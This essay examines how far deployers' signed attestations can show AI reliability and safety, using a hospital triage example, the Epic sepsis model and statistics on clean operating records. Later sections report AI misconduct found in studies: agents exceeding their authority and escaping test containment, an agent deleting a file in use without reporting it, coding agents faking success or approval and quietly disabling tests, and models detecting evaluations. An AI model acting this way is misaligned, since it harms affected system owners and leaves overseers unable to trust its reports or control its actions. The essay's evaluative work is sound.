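# Deployer Attestation as Evidence of AI Reliability and Safety

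## What a deployer's attestation is

A deployer's attestation is a signed statement in which an organisation that uses an AI system, such as a hospital, bank or employer, vouches for how the system has performed in its own work. The statement is one way for regulators, other buyers and the public to learn whether the system works in everyday use. The company that built the system and outside auditors can also supply evidence.

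Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an AI tool for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by how soon they need a doctor. In January, the chief medical officer signs a statement that the tool missed fewer than 2% of urgent cases over the previous calendar year. The statement is based on a count of that year's patients. Of the 50,000 the department saw, 4,000 turned out to need urgent care, and the tool rated 60 of those (1.5%) as able to wait.

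Anyone who wants to rely on a deployer's attestation needs to know who signed it, what they claimed, what conditions and period the claim covers, what evidence supports it, and what the consequence is if it is false.

The hospital signs through a named officer, and how far the signature commits it depends on the wording. CMS is the agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. Under its *Calendar Year 2026 Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program Guide* (2026), hospitals that report on their electronic records acknowledge that the data are accurate and complete "to the best of their knowledge". A hospital that never looked for missed cases could sign this in good faith.

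The claim is a fraction, so its numerator and denominator both need definitions. If the hospital had divided its 60 misses by all 50,000 patients, it could have reported 0.12%, which sounds more than ten times better but describes the same 60 people. The conditions under which the claim holds matter as much. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats a reliability claim as valid only when it comes with a definition of failure, documented evidence and an operating envelope, meaning the users, inputs and tools for which the claim holds. For the triage tool, the envelope would include the software version, whether the claim covers children, and whether a nurse could overrule the rating.

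A calendar year is a safe period to use because the hospital cannot choose its dates. For several of its measures, CMS accepts any continuous 180 days within 2026 that the hospital selects. Because hospitals submit the data in early 2027, a hospital could in principle pick whichever 180 days look best.

The triage statement's weakest part is its evidence. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect the two. The hospital's evidence is a list of 60 recorded misses, but its claim covers all misses. To connect them, the hospital needs an argument that it finds nearly every urgent patient whom the tool told to wait, including any who gave up, went home and were admitted elsewhere. If 21 such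 patients were missing from the records, the true share would exceed 2%.

Finally, the signer must face consequences if the statement is false. In 2019 Coffey Health System, which runs a 25-bed hospital in Kansas, paid $250,000 to settle an allegation that it had falsely attested to doing security risk analyses of its electronic records, according to the Department of Justice's *Kansas Hospital Agrees to Pay $250,000 To Settle False Claims Act Allegations*. Two individuals brought the case under a law that lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf, and they stood to receive about $50,000 of the money. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the attestation was false.

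The invented triage statement attests to a result, which is much more than the Medicare programme asks hospitals to sign about AI. For 2026, CMS requires each hospital to attest "Yes" to having assessed itself against eight federal checklists, the SAFER Guides. A hospital that fails the programme's requirements loses three quarters of its yearly payment increase. One of the checklists, *Organizational Responsibilities* (2025), from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, covers AI. It recommends that developers, record-system vendors and hospitals share responsibility for AI safety, and hospitals grade themselves on a five-point scale that starts at "not implemented". But the hospital attests only that it completed the self-assessment, so it can truthfully answer "Yes" even if it gave itself the lowest grade on AI.

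### The parties, and the system between them

Three kinds of organisation could vouch for the triage tool. The developer, which EU law calls the provider, builds an AI model or system and supplies it to others. The deployer uses it. A third party, such as an auditor, evaluator or regulator, does neither.

The European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines a deployer as any person, company, public authority or other body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. A nurse reads the triage tool's ratings on the hospital's authority, so the hospital is the deployer and answers for the tool. Yesiltuna (2026) records that an earlier version of the Act called this role the "user", a word that in ordinary speech fits the nurse better than the hospital's management. Patients neither choose nor operate the tool, but the Act's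 preamble, in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 13 Deployer*, acknowledges that a system may affect people other than its deployer.

The hospital also runs more than the developer trained. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. The system is the model plus everything around it, including the software that feeds it patient records, the threshold above which a case counts as urgent, the screen, and the staff who act on the rating. Pan and colleagues describe a system failure in which each component, looked at alone, seems to have worked. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

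So a developer's test of the model cannot replace a test of the hospital's system. That system can also change after it is tested, because many applications depend on a model that another company maintains. Lee and colleagues point out that this company may update the model without the system owner having any control over it. Pan and colleagues propose that the owner record every change of model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest whatever the change affects, since evidence about the old configuration may no longer hold. If the triage tool's model changed in June, the hospital's annual figure is an average over the old system and the one now in use.

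### First, second and third party

The standard vocabulary for statements of this kind is ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), usually known by its number, ISO/IEC 17000. It classifies an assessment by the assessor's relation to the object under assessment:

- A first party provides the object, or is itself the object.
- A second party has a user interest in the object, as a purchaser does.
- A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

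An outside consultant who audits the hospital on its behalf and under its control is still performing a first-party assessment. Regulators are harder to classify. ISO/IEC list regulators that enforce consumer-protection law as examples of second parties, because they represent users, but the plainer sense of "third party" used above would include them.

In this vocabulary, attestation means issuing a statement that "fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". A first-party attestation is called a declaration and a third-party one a certification. ISO/IEC note that there is no corresponding term for second-party attestation. This is probably because a buyer inspects a supplier to decide whether to buy, and has little reason to publish what it found. Under the standard, an attestation provides no legal guarantee by itself. A contract or a statute has to add one, as US law did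 in the Kansas case. The signed statements that matter here are those for which the signer is legally accountable.

In this scheme, the hospital is a second party to the model it bought, because it did not build the model but needs it to work. It is also a first party when it describes its own emergency department, since it provides the triage service. The 2% figure involves both roles. As a judgment of the developer's product, it comes from a customer who may be glad to blame the supplier for a bad year. But it also describes the hospital's own care, and the hospital may be tempted to make that look better than it was.

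A deployer's declaration can also be false through someone else's fault. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $57.25 Million*, Greenway Health, a Florida developer of electronic records software, paid that amount to settle allegations that it caused its customers to submit false claims to the government by misrepresenting what its product could do. If the allegations are true, the customers signed untrue statements because of what the developer had told them.

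Third-party certification removes the deployer's self-interest, which is why Kim (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, builds an assurance process around third parties. Readers still need to ask what the certifier examined. In July 2026 Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced that it was the first in the United States to earn a certification for responsible use of AI from the Joint Commission, an independent non-profit body. The Joint Commission had reviewed its governance, privacy safeguards, monitoring, staff training and similar arrangements. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reported at the programme's launch that it does not validate or certify individual products. The certificate is therefore third-party evidence about a deployer's organisation, but it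 does not show how many urgent cases any particular tool misses.

Even an independent certifier can be deceived if the developer controls what it sees. The American Hospital Association (2017) reported that the records vendor eClinicalWorks and some of its employees agreed in 2017 to pay $155 million to settle allegations, including one that the company had concealed from its certifier that its software did not meet the requirements.

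### Attestation in computer security

In computer security, attestation has a narrower meaning. It is a procedure by which a machine proves what hardware it is and what software it is running. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, describes the steps. The manufacturer builds a secret cryptographic key into a device and issues a certificate for it. The device uses that key to sign claims about its own state. A separate verifier checks the signature, compares the claims with a policy, and then grants or withholds access.

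A procedure like this could support only the line in the hospital's statement about which software version ran. It doesn't show whether the tool rated patients correctly. The device typically reports a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the code, and the Trusted Computing Group concedes that a hash becomes meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit of that code. Even a perfect cryptographic attestation can show that a triage tool ran unaltered all year when the tool itself was bad. Tamper-evident logs, which reveal later changes to a record, have a similar limit. From here on, "attestation" without an adjective means an organisation's signed statement.

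### Reliability and safety

The triage statement concerns reliability, which is the probability that a system does its task correctly over repeated uses under stated conditions. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm, whether or not the system did the task. People often confuse the two, but a deployer that certifies one has not certified the other.

Suppose the tool fails to rate one patient in five, but always passes those patients straight to a nurse who has time to rate them properly. The tool is unreliable, but nobody is harmed. Now suppose a second tool rates 999 patients in 1,000 correctly, but the remaining one is nearly always a young woman having a heart attack, whom it sends to the waiting room. Its reliability is excellent by most standards, but no emergency department should accept it.

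The gap also appears in systems that act on their own. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, delegated work to other agents. In some of these hierarchies, agents exceeded their authority more often when the chains of delegation were longer, even where they completed more of their tasks. In those cases, a deployer that tracked only completed tasks would have recorded an improvement.

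Pan and colleagues prefer a broader notion of reliability. They count an unauthorised action or a privacy breach as a failure even when the output is right, and they count it as a success when a system recognises that its reasoning is unsupported and hands the case to a person. That makes sense for an engineer designing a system, but the narrower definitions are more useful for a signed statement because reliability and safety call for different records. A hospital can estimate reliability by comparing ratings with later diagnoses, but it has to follow patients to learn about harm. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US health-quality organisation, similarly separates a model's statistical performance from its effect on patients. It notes that measuring the effect means linking predictions to later clinical events, which takes a lot of resources. A single combined score would let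 a hospital report on both properties without following patients.

### When one company is both developer and deployer

One company can be both developer and deployer, unlike in the cases so far, where the developer sold something to the deployer. A robotaxi company may write the driving software and run the fleet itself. An AI laboratory trains a model and then uses agents built on it to work on its own code. EU law allows one body to hold both roles. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider may put a system into service "for own use", and a company that builds a system around a model may have made the model itself. The company then has both legal roles at once.

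In the terms of ISO/IEC 17000, though, the robotaxi company is a first party towards both its software and its fleet. This removes the separate purchaser, who would have its own reasons to look for faults. An internal safety team does not replace that purchaser, because a team under the company's control is part of the first party. The same is true of a subsidiary that takes orders from the same parent.

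The merger also makes faults easier to find and fix. The robotaxi company can trace a collision to the line of code and correct it without persuading a supplier, whereas a hospital that finds a missed heart attack can see the patient but not the training data. Some evidence suggests that organisations check tools more when they build them themselves. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) reports that Nong and colleagues found local evaluation of predictive models more common in US hospitals that had developed the models themselves. It was also more common in hospitals with high operating margins and in those belonging to larger systems, so money and staff may explain part of the difference.

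Someone else can sometimes take the missing buyer's place. Robotaxi passengers have an interest as users, and so, on the ISO/IEC view, does a regulator acting for them. A laboratory that uses its own agents internally is a harder case because it may have no outside users. The people with the most at stake can be strangers to the laboratory. Pan and colleagues point to cybersecurity evaluations in which AI agents got past their nominal containment, or used connections left open to them, and affected real systems. Part of what they cite comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which build such agents. When a laboratory runs the test, it is the developer, the deployer and the keeper of the logs. Unless the law requires the laboratory to report, the owner of an affected system may be the only outsider able to notice anything.

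A company that deploys its own model can sign two separate statements, one as developer about the model before use and one as deployer about its operation afterwards. Both are still first-party declarations, but separating them prevents the company from substituting a good test result for a good operating record and gives outsiders two specific claims to check.

NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, took the position in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that "AI actors" should have to prove that their systems perform as claimed, and keep proving it throughout a system's life. That puts the burden on the industry without dividing it up. Dividing it is hard because, as Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* on a May 2026 meeting describes, the deployer bears the consequences when a system fails but sees little of how it was built and validated. An auditor doesn't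 share the developer's or deployer's interests, but sees only what they agree or are required to show. For any given claim about an AI system in use, the question is which evidence should come from the developer, the deployer or a third party.

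## What developers, deployers and third parties can each observe

No single organisation sees everything that matters about an AI system in use. A signer can vouch only for what it could observe, so even an honest attestation has gaps.

People who monitor AI systems professionally complain about these gaps. In April and May 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, held three workshops on monitoring AI after release with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts from universities and industry. The center also reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), usually known as NIST AI 800-4, sorts this material into six kinds of monitoring: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, security, legal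 compliance, and large-scale effects on society.

Some of the difficulties it lists affect one kind of monitoring, such as keeping logs when a system runs across many computers. Others affect all six kinds, such as poor visibility and a lack of information sharing about data, model components and incidents. The list covers problems raised by practitioners or in papers, so it doesn't show how common each one is.

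For the hospital with the triage tool, these problems would matter most when the ratings got worse. The hospital could notice that a growing number of urgent patients were ending up in the waiting room. To find out why, it might need to know whether the developer had changed the model, and the developer might need to know whether nurses had started entering symptoms differently.

### The developer's view

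A developer can study a model before anyone else uses it. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company runs fixed sets of tests, monitors its models during training and in use, and conducts adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. A developer can also examine the model's internal workings, which a hospital or bank that pays to use the model over the internet usually cannot do.

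Developers also keep records on a scale that few customers could match. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched for such cases. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and they included a fourth incident, from January.

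It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

No hospital could run a search like that. But Anthropic had the evidence of the January incident for about seven months before noticing it while preparing files for an outsider. The second pass also relied on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour, so it could have missed problems that neither the model being judged nor the model judging it would recognise.

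A developer with many customers could also see patterns that individual customers may miss. If a thousand hospitals each have the same failure once a year, each may put it down to bad luck.

Developers can't always see how customers use their models. Some customers' contracts forbid the developer to retain their data, which leaves it with no records to search when a problem comes to light. A developer that releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, may not know who is running it, because the logs are on the users' own machines. Organisations with confidential records have the most reason to choose one of these arrangements. Developers may therefore see least of how their models are used in places like hospitals and banks, where failures can do serious harm.

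Even complete logs leave out most of what happens after an AI system responds. The triage tool's developer might see that a woman was told she could wait, but not that she came back by ambulance the next morning.

### The deployer's view

The hospital would see the ambulance and know that the woman was diabetic, that the department was short of staff that night, and whether a nurse had tried to overrule the rating. Such corrections are useful evidence because they come from someone who knew the case, but they are incomplete because a tired nurse may accept every rating, including the wrong ones, and leave no corrections on record.

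Most of what a deployer cannot observe is on the supplier's side, including the model's internals, unannounced updates and failures at other deployers. If one hospital finds that a tool gives wrong assessments for patients taking a common heart drug, it may have reasons not to report the fault, and other hospitals would then have to discover it with their own patients.

A large organisation can lose track of which AI systems it runs. New York City requires its agencies to report certain uses of AI every year, so the city's list depends on what each agency knows about its own software and what it counts as AI. The New York State Comptroller's 2023 audit, *Artificial Intelligence Governance*, examined four agencies and found that the city had no effective framework for governing AI and that the agencies' own approaches were ad hoc and incomplete.

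### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a hospital measuring something different from what a developer had reported involves a model for warning staff which patients are likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, built the model and trained it on pooled data from three health care organisations. Every 20 minutes, the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 from a patient's record, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert.

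Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, then tested the model on 38,455 of the centre's hospitalisations and found an AUC of 0.63. Michigan was not one of the three organisations that had supplied the training data. Wong, Otles and colleagues published the result in 2021, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

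The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a coin flip has 0.5. The model ranked such pairs correctly about four times in five according to Epic's figures, but less than two times in three according to Michigan's.

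An AUC summarises performance across all alert thresholds, so a hospital can't use it alone to predict how alerts will perform at the threshold it chooses. Michigan used a threshold of 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8. At that threshold, the model raised alerts in 6,971 of the 38,455 hospitalisations. Of those patients, 843 had sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false alarms. The model missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, so it caught a third of the cases.

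Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different definitions of sepsis. No single test identifies the condition, so researchers have to decide which patients had it and when it began. The Michigan team used criteria from two federal health agencies, based on signs of infection and failing organs. Epic had relied on billing codes and on when doctors intervened. Karandeep Singh, the senior author, objected that this in effect trained the model to predict which sepsis cases doctors would recognise and when. Epic replied that the study did not account for the tuning a hospital does before it switches the model on.

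Both points have some merit. Tuning can change which patients trigger an alert, and Michigan's result came from one medical centre. But moving the threshold cannot raise an AUC, because the ranking of patients stays the same. Epic's reply is therefore valid only if tuning means adjusting the model itself to local patients. In that case, its published figures were a poor guide to the performance a hospital would get on the first day.

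*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model Across 9 Networked Hospitals in the US* (Lyons et al., 2023) found that the model's performance varied between hospitals, even though all nine belonged to one network. A hospital that wants to know how well such a model works on its own patients therefore cannot rely on results from another hospital in its network.

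Singh's objection led to a further test. If doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered antibiotics, a high score gives them little new information, and the score may be high because of that order. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. It evaluated the same model on the same patients in three ways, changing only which predictions counted.

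| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the first row is better than anything Epic had reported, and the result in the last row is slightly worse than chance. In the last row, 5% of alerts were correct, which is about what a hospital would have got by sending alerts for patients at random, since 4.9% of all the hospitalisations involved sepsis.

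The last row has its own weaknesses. The researchers could not directly observe when doctors suspected sepsis, so they treated any of four orders as a sign of suspicion: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, though a lactate test may be routine. The AUC varied with the order used, from 0.61 when they cut off predictions at the order for fluids alone to 0.53 when they cut them off at the blood culture. The model also has less data early in a stay, which would hurt any model. Still, some sign of treatment came before the sepsis criteria were met in 85% of the sepsis cases, so for most of these patients, a warning just before that point would have reached a doctor who was already acting.

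A chief medical officer at Michigan could have truthfully attested to any of the three AUCs. Telling them apart requires knowing the minute at which someone ordered a blood test, and only the deployer's records contain that information. A reader of the attestation would need to know which predictions the hospital had counted.

Casey Ross of the health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. All of the data in Kamran and colleagues' study predate that overhaul, so the 0.47 was measured on an older version.

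Michigan could do this work because it is a research university with data scientists on its staff. Other hospitals often do less. In the 2023 national survey that Nong and colleagues used to compare home-built and purchased models, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested for bias. So about 40% of all US hospitals had tested accuracy locally. The hospitals reported this themselves, and they could answer yes after a study like Michigan's or after a quick check in a spreadsheet.

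### What access allows third parties to see

Outsiders can learn a lot by testing a product that anyone can buy. In December 2026 the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publicly reports how models behave on the firm's safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a shortcut that makes a task look done. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

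*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the models, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%.

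Running the same tests on every model lets a buyer compare suppliers, which neither a developer's own tests nor a single deployer's records would allow. The results also depend heavily on the exact version. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so a deployer that certified only that it used "Gemini" would have told readers almost nothing about how often its model cheated in these tests.

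Gray Swan can also recognise failures more easily than a deployer can, because it built the scenario and knows that the deleted file was in use. A deployer might learn this only when the other team's work broke, and might never trace the damage to the agent.

But an average over 25 scenarios does not predict results in any particular office, because it weights each scenario equally, while a company may face one of those situations every day and never face the rest. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of models' training data. This is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot easily judge whether a given item was fair.

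An evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to see more than a customer sees. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) assessed how far the model could automate AI research. METR had access to the model over the internet and some information from Anthropic, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR disclosed these arrangements itself, and nothing in its disclosure shows that Anthropic softened a conclusion. For a broader picture, METR refers readers to a separate assessment that drew on much more internal information.

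Some evaluators now work inside the developer's offices. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes a six-week arrangement in which staff of Transluce, a research organisation, review OpenAI's internal alignment tests on site to learn how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce has much closer access than Gray Swan, but reviewing these tests wouldn't show how OpenAI's models perform in an emergency department.

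Developers can also withdraw access that depends on their consent. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released the model without giving it to the institute, the British government's testing body, which it had never bypassed before. Outsiders can still buy access to a model and test it after release, as Gray Swan does, but by then customers are using it.

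### When a model suspects a test

Developers and third parties both rely heavily on tests, so they assume that a model behaves roughly the same way in tests as it does in real use. That assumption is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and in 96% of runs in one test the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December 2026 findings.

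Awareness of a possible test need not change a model's behaviour, so the 96% doesn't show that the results were wrong. Anthropic measured the effect on behaviour more directly. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test shaped what the model did. The scores indicated that awareness affected a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) quotes these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and complains that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of the change in behaviour.

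In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' safety decisions in tests with comparable decisions in real use, which only a company with access to real traffic can do. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better when they thought someone was watching. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose did, with opposite effects depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

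These results come from one developer and depend on its judgement of which real decisions are comparable. If they also hold elsewhere, a buyer cannot correct a supplier's test scores by subtracting a fixed amount, because the error can go either way and varies between models. That makes records of real use more valuable, because they would count actual failures, such as 60 urgent patients missed by the triage tool in a year, however the tool classified the situation.

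Such records can still mislead when the AI system writes part of them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some agents claimed approval they had never received from a reviewing agent. Others reasoned that they should not disable a test, then quietly disabled it.

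An agent assigned to update a set of tests failed to convert one of them, deleted it, and reported with a green tick that it had converted the tests. Its written reasoning mentioned the deletion, so a deployer that kept and read the reasoning would have caught it, while one that only counted green ticks would have recorded a success.

Reading an agent's reasoning may not keep working as a way to monitor it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AISI, reports that several properties that let a monitor catch an agent misbehaving are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Rao and colleagues also list deceptive behaviour among the things practitioners find hard to identify after release.

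A deployer can be more confident of facts that it doesn't learn from the agent. The company in Zhang's example could count the tests before and after the session, and the hospital can look up the diagnosis that a doctor made the next day. Neither check would catch an agent that did its task properly but also copied a confidential file, unless another system had logged the copying.

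## How much an operating record can prove

A clinic uses an AI agent to renew repeat prescriptions. The clinic counts a renewal as a failure if a pharmacist would have refused it, for example because the patient now takes a drug that interacts with the one being renewed. The agent has handled 3,000 renewals with no recorded failures, and the clinic can truthfully attest to that. But another clinic considering buying the agent wants to know how often it will fail in the future, and a clean record only puts an upper limit on that rate.

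To find the limit, we can ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean record became implausible. If each renewal fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n renewals in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally draw the line where this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

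When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For 3,000 renewals the bound is 0.1%, or one in 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, the clinic would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record.

The agent may be much better than that, but the clinic can't claim so from this record. Replacing the 3 with 4.6 gives the 99% confidence bound, 0.15%. A single recorded failure would raise the 95% bound to 0.16%.

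Drug companies also apply the rule of three, under regulatory requirements, to side effects that never appeared in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients.

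### Unnoticed failures, old versions and repeated cases

The clinic may notice only one wrong renewal in five, because most of the patients affected come to no obvious harm and never complain. Let d be the detection rate, the share of real failures that the clinic notices and records. Each renewal now produces a recorded failure with probability pd, so the rule of three limits pd instead of p, and the bound on the true failure rate becomes

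p ≈ 3/(nd)

If the clinic has a 20% chance of noticing each wrong renewal (d = 0.2), the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. At a 0.5% error rate, the agent would have made about 15 wrong renewals. The clinic would expect to notice three of them but would have a 5% chance of noticing none.

A clean record can't be used to estimate d, because a clinic that never looks for failures also records none. To estimate d, the clinic could plant 50 wrong renewals and count how many the staff catch. If they catch 10, the estimate of d is 20%, but with only 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 34%. If d were 10%, the bound would be 1%.

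Now suppose the developer has replaced the model behind the agent, and only the latest 600 renewals ran on the current version. If the clinic discards the older renewals, n falls to 600 and the bound rises to 3/(600 × 0.2), or 2.5%.

Even those 600 renewals are not 600 separate tests. If they came from 100 patients with six renewals each, the agent mostly saw the same list of drugs six times. Survey statisticians correct for such grouping with the design effect, the factor by which it inflates the variance of an estimate:

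design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of uses in each group, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of two uses in the same group. The outcome of a use is whether the clinic recorded a failure. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With m = 6 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2, so the 600 renewals count as 300 and the bound doubles to 5%. If ρ were 1, the clinic would learn no more from six renewals for one patient than from one renewal, and the 600 would count as 100. The correction is approximate for a clean record because the formula describes the variance of an average.

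The clinic can't estimate ρ from a record in which every outcome is the same, but repeated tests give some idea of it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run an agent several times on each task and measure how consistent the outcomes are. Their score averages (2s − 1)² over all tasks, where s is the share of runs on a task that succeeded. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if half the runs on every task succeed. Users generally want a consistent agent, but consistency makes repeated cases less informative. If a perfectly consistent agent is tested six times on each of 100 drug lists and passes every time, the 600 passes are only as informative as 100.

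Failures also bunch together in real operation. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements, events in which a self-driving car left autonomous mode, from four companies' tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. If the events had been independent, their monthly counts would have varied around the trend about as much as a Poisson distribution predicts. The variance was close to this prediction for Cruise and Zoox, but about twice as large for Waymo and three times as large for Pony AI. Waymo's miles therefore provided roughly as much information as half as many independent miles would have. Its disengagement rate appeared to fall by 2% a month, but after Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variance, they could not distinguish the decline from zero.

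### Which deployers publish

So far the reader has seen one clinic's record. If many clinics use the agent, the reader also needs to know why this clinic published its record.

If the true failure rate is 0.1% and every clinic notices every failure, the chance of a clean record over 3,000 independent renewals is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Among 1,000 such clinics, about 50 will have a clean record by luck, although the average is three failures per clinic. If only those 50 publish, readers will see only true statements, none of which mentions a failure.

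A reader who adds up those statements gets 150,000 renewals without a failure. The rule of three would then put the failure rate below 0.002%, but the true rate is 50 times that limit. If all 1,000 clinics had published, the reader would have seen about 3,000 failures in three million renewals.

The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how many of the deployers who could have published did so. *Missing data as data* illustrates this with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents report that they had none, burglary is probably rare there, but the same report from only 10% of residents is much weaker evidence. For a similar reason, drug regulators' guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The guidance recommends the rule of three instead, even though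 this can overstate how common a side effect is when no trial observed it.

### Pooling records

Pooling works if the 50 clinics agree to combine their records before any of them knows its own result. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, they would expect about 150 failures in total, so a clean pooled record would rule that rate out. If they recorded 150 failures, they could place the rate between about 0.085% and 0.117%, whereas a single clinic with three failures could only place it between about 0.02% and 0.29%.

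The table gives the 95% upper bound when nobody has recorded a failure, adding one correction in each row.

| Correction added | One clinic | 50 clinics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| Staff notice one failure in five | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Only 600 renewals per clinic are on the current version | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| Each patient has six related renewals | 5% | 0.1% |

With all the corrections, it takes 50 clinics to support the claim that one clinic at first seemed able to make alone.

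The sum is meaningful only if the clinics define a failure in the same way, count the same unit of exposure, run the same version and treat similar patients. Their detection rates can differ as long as they are known. Each clinic adds its own n × d to the denominator, so a clinic that detects few of its failures adds little. The clinics' failures must also be independent. If all 50 rely on one drug database and it is wrong for a day, they may all fail together, and the pool then contains much less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

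When true failure rates differ between deployers, a pooled rate may fit none of them. The sepsis model's performance varied even among nine hospitals in one network. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) found a similar problem when estimating what insurers should charge for robotaxis. It used 648 crashes of any severity that Waymo reported in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate was 5.59 crashes per million miles, but Phoenix had 2.90 and Austin 10.15. When Jang left out one city, a single rate for the others predicted its crashes poorly. Models that allowed cities to differ did much better.

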